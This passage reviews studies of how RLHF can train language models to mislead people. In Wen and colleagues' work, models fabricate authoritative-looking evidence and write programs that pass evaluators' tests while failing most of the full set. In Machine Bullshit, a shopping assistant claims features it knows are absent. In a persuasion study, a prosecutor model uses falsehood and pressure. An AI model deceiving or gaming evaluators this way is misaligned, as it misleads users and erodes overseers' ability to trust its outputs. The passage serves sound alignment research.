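People then judged the output for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 evaluators of the arguments had three minutes per question, and the 10 evaluators of the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
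|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. A lack of effort cannot explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

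After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that looked more authoritative. The programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from the model before RLHF.

The study gives stronger evidence about the cause than a company's account of a product, because it includes a control. When Wen and colleagues trained on a reward for correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The optimiser and the prompts were therefore good enough, and the reward was at fault. In the programming task, the faulty reward came from a pair of automatic tests, so the result there applies to an imitation of human judgement. The scores from these tests had a correlation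 of 0.59 with evaluators' ratings, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

The models were small, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length properly. Experts with more time might have caught more errors. But labellers and users are often in a hurry too. Anyone who compared these models by asking such people which answer is right would have concluded that RLHF had improved them.

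Later work tested whether a model that misleads people can no longer distinguish true from false. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model acted as a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a particular feature. Its information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or left this unknown.

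| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options of a multiple-choice question. These beliefs changed less than its claims. The model seems to have kept much of the underlying information after RLHF, but what it told the user was less closely linked to what it represented as true. The figures depend on a language model's classification of the claims. They also come from training that rewarded only immediate satisfaction, so they do not estimate the effect in products whose rewards also include accuracy.

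*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) replaces preferences with a direct reward for persuasion. In its experiment, a model plays a prosecutor and earns reward only for raising a juror's stated probability of conviction. Training increased the model's use of false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror's beliefs, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. A juror who is hard to persuade is not necessarily well informed, but the result suggests that more sceptical evaluators may not protect against this failure if the reward still depends only on convincing them.
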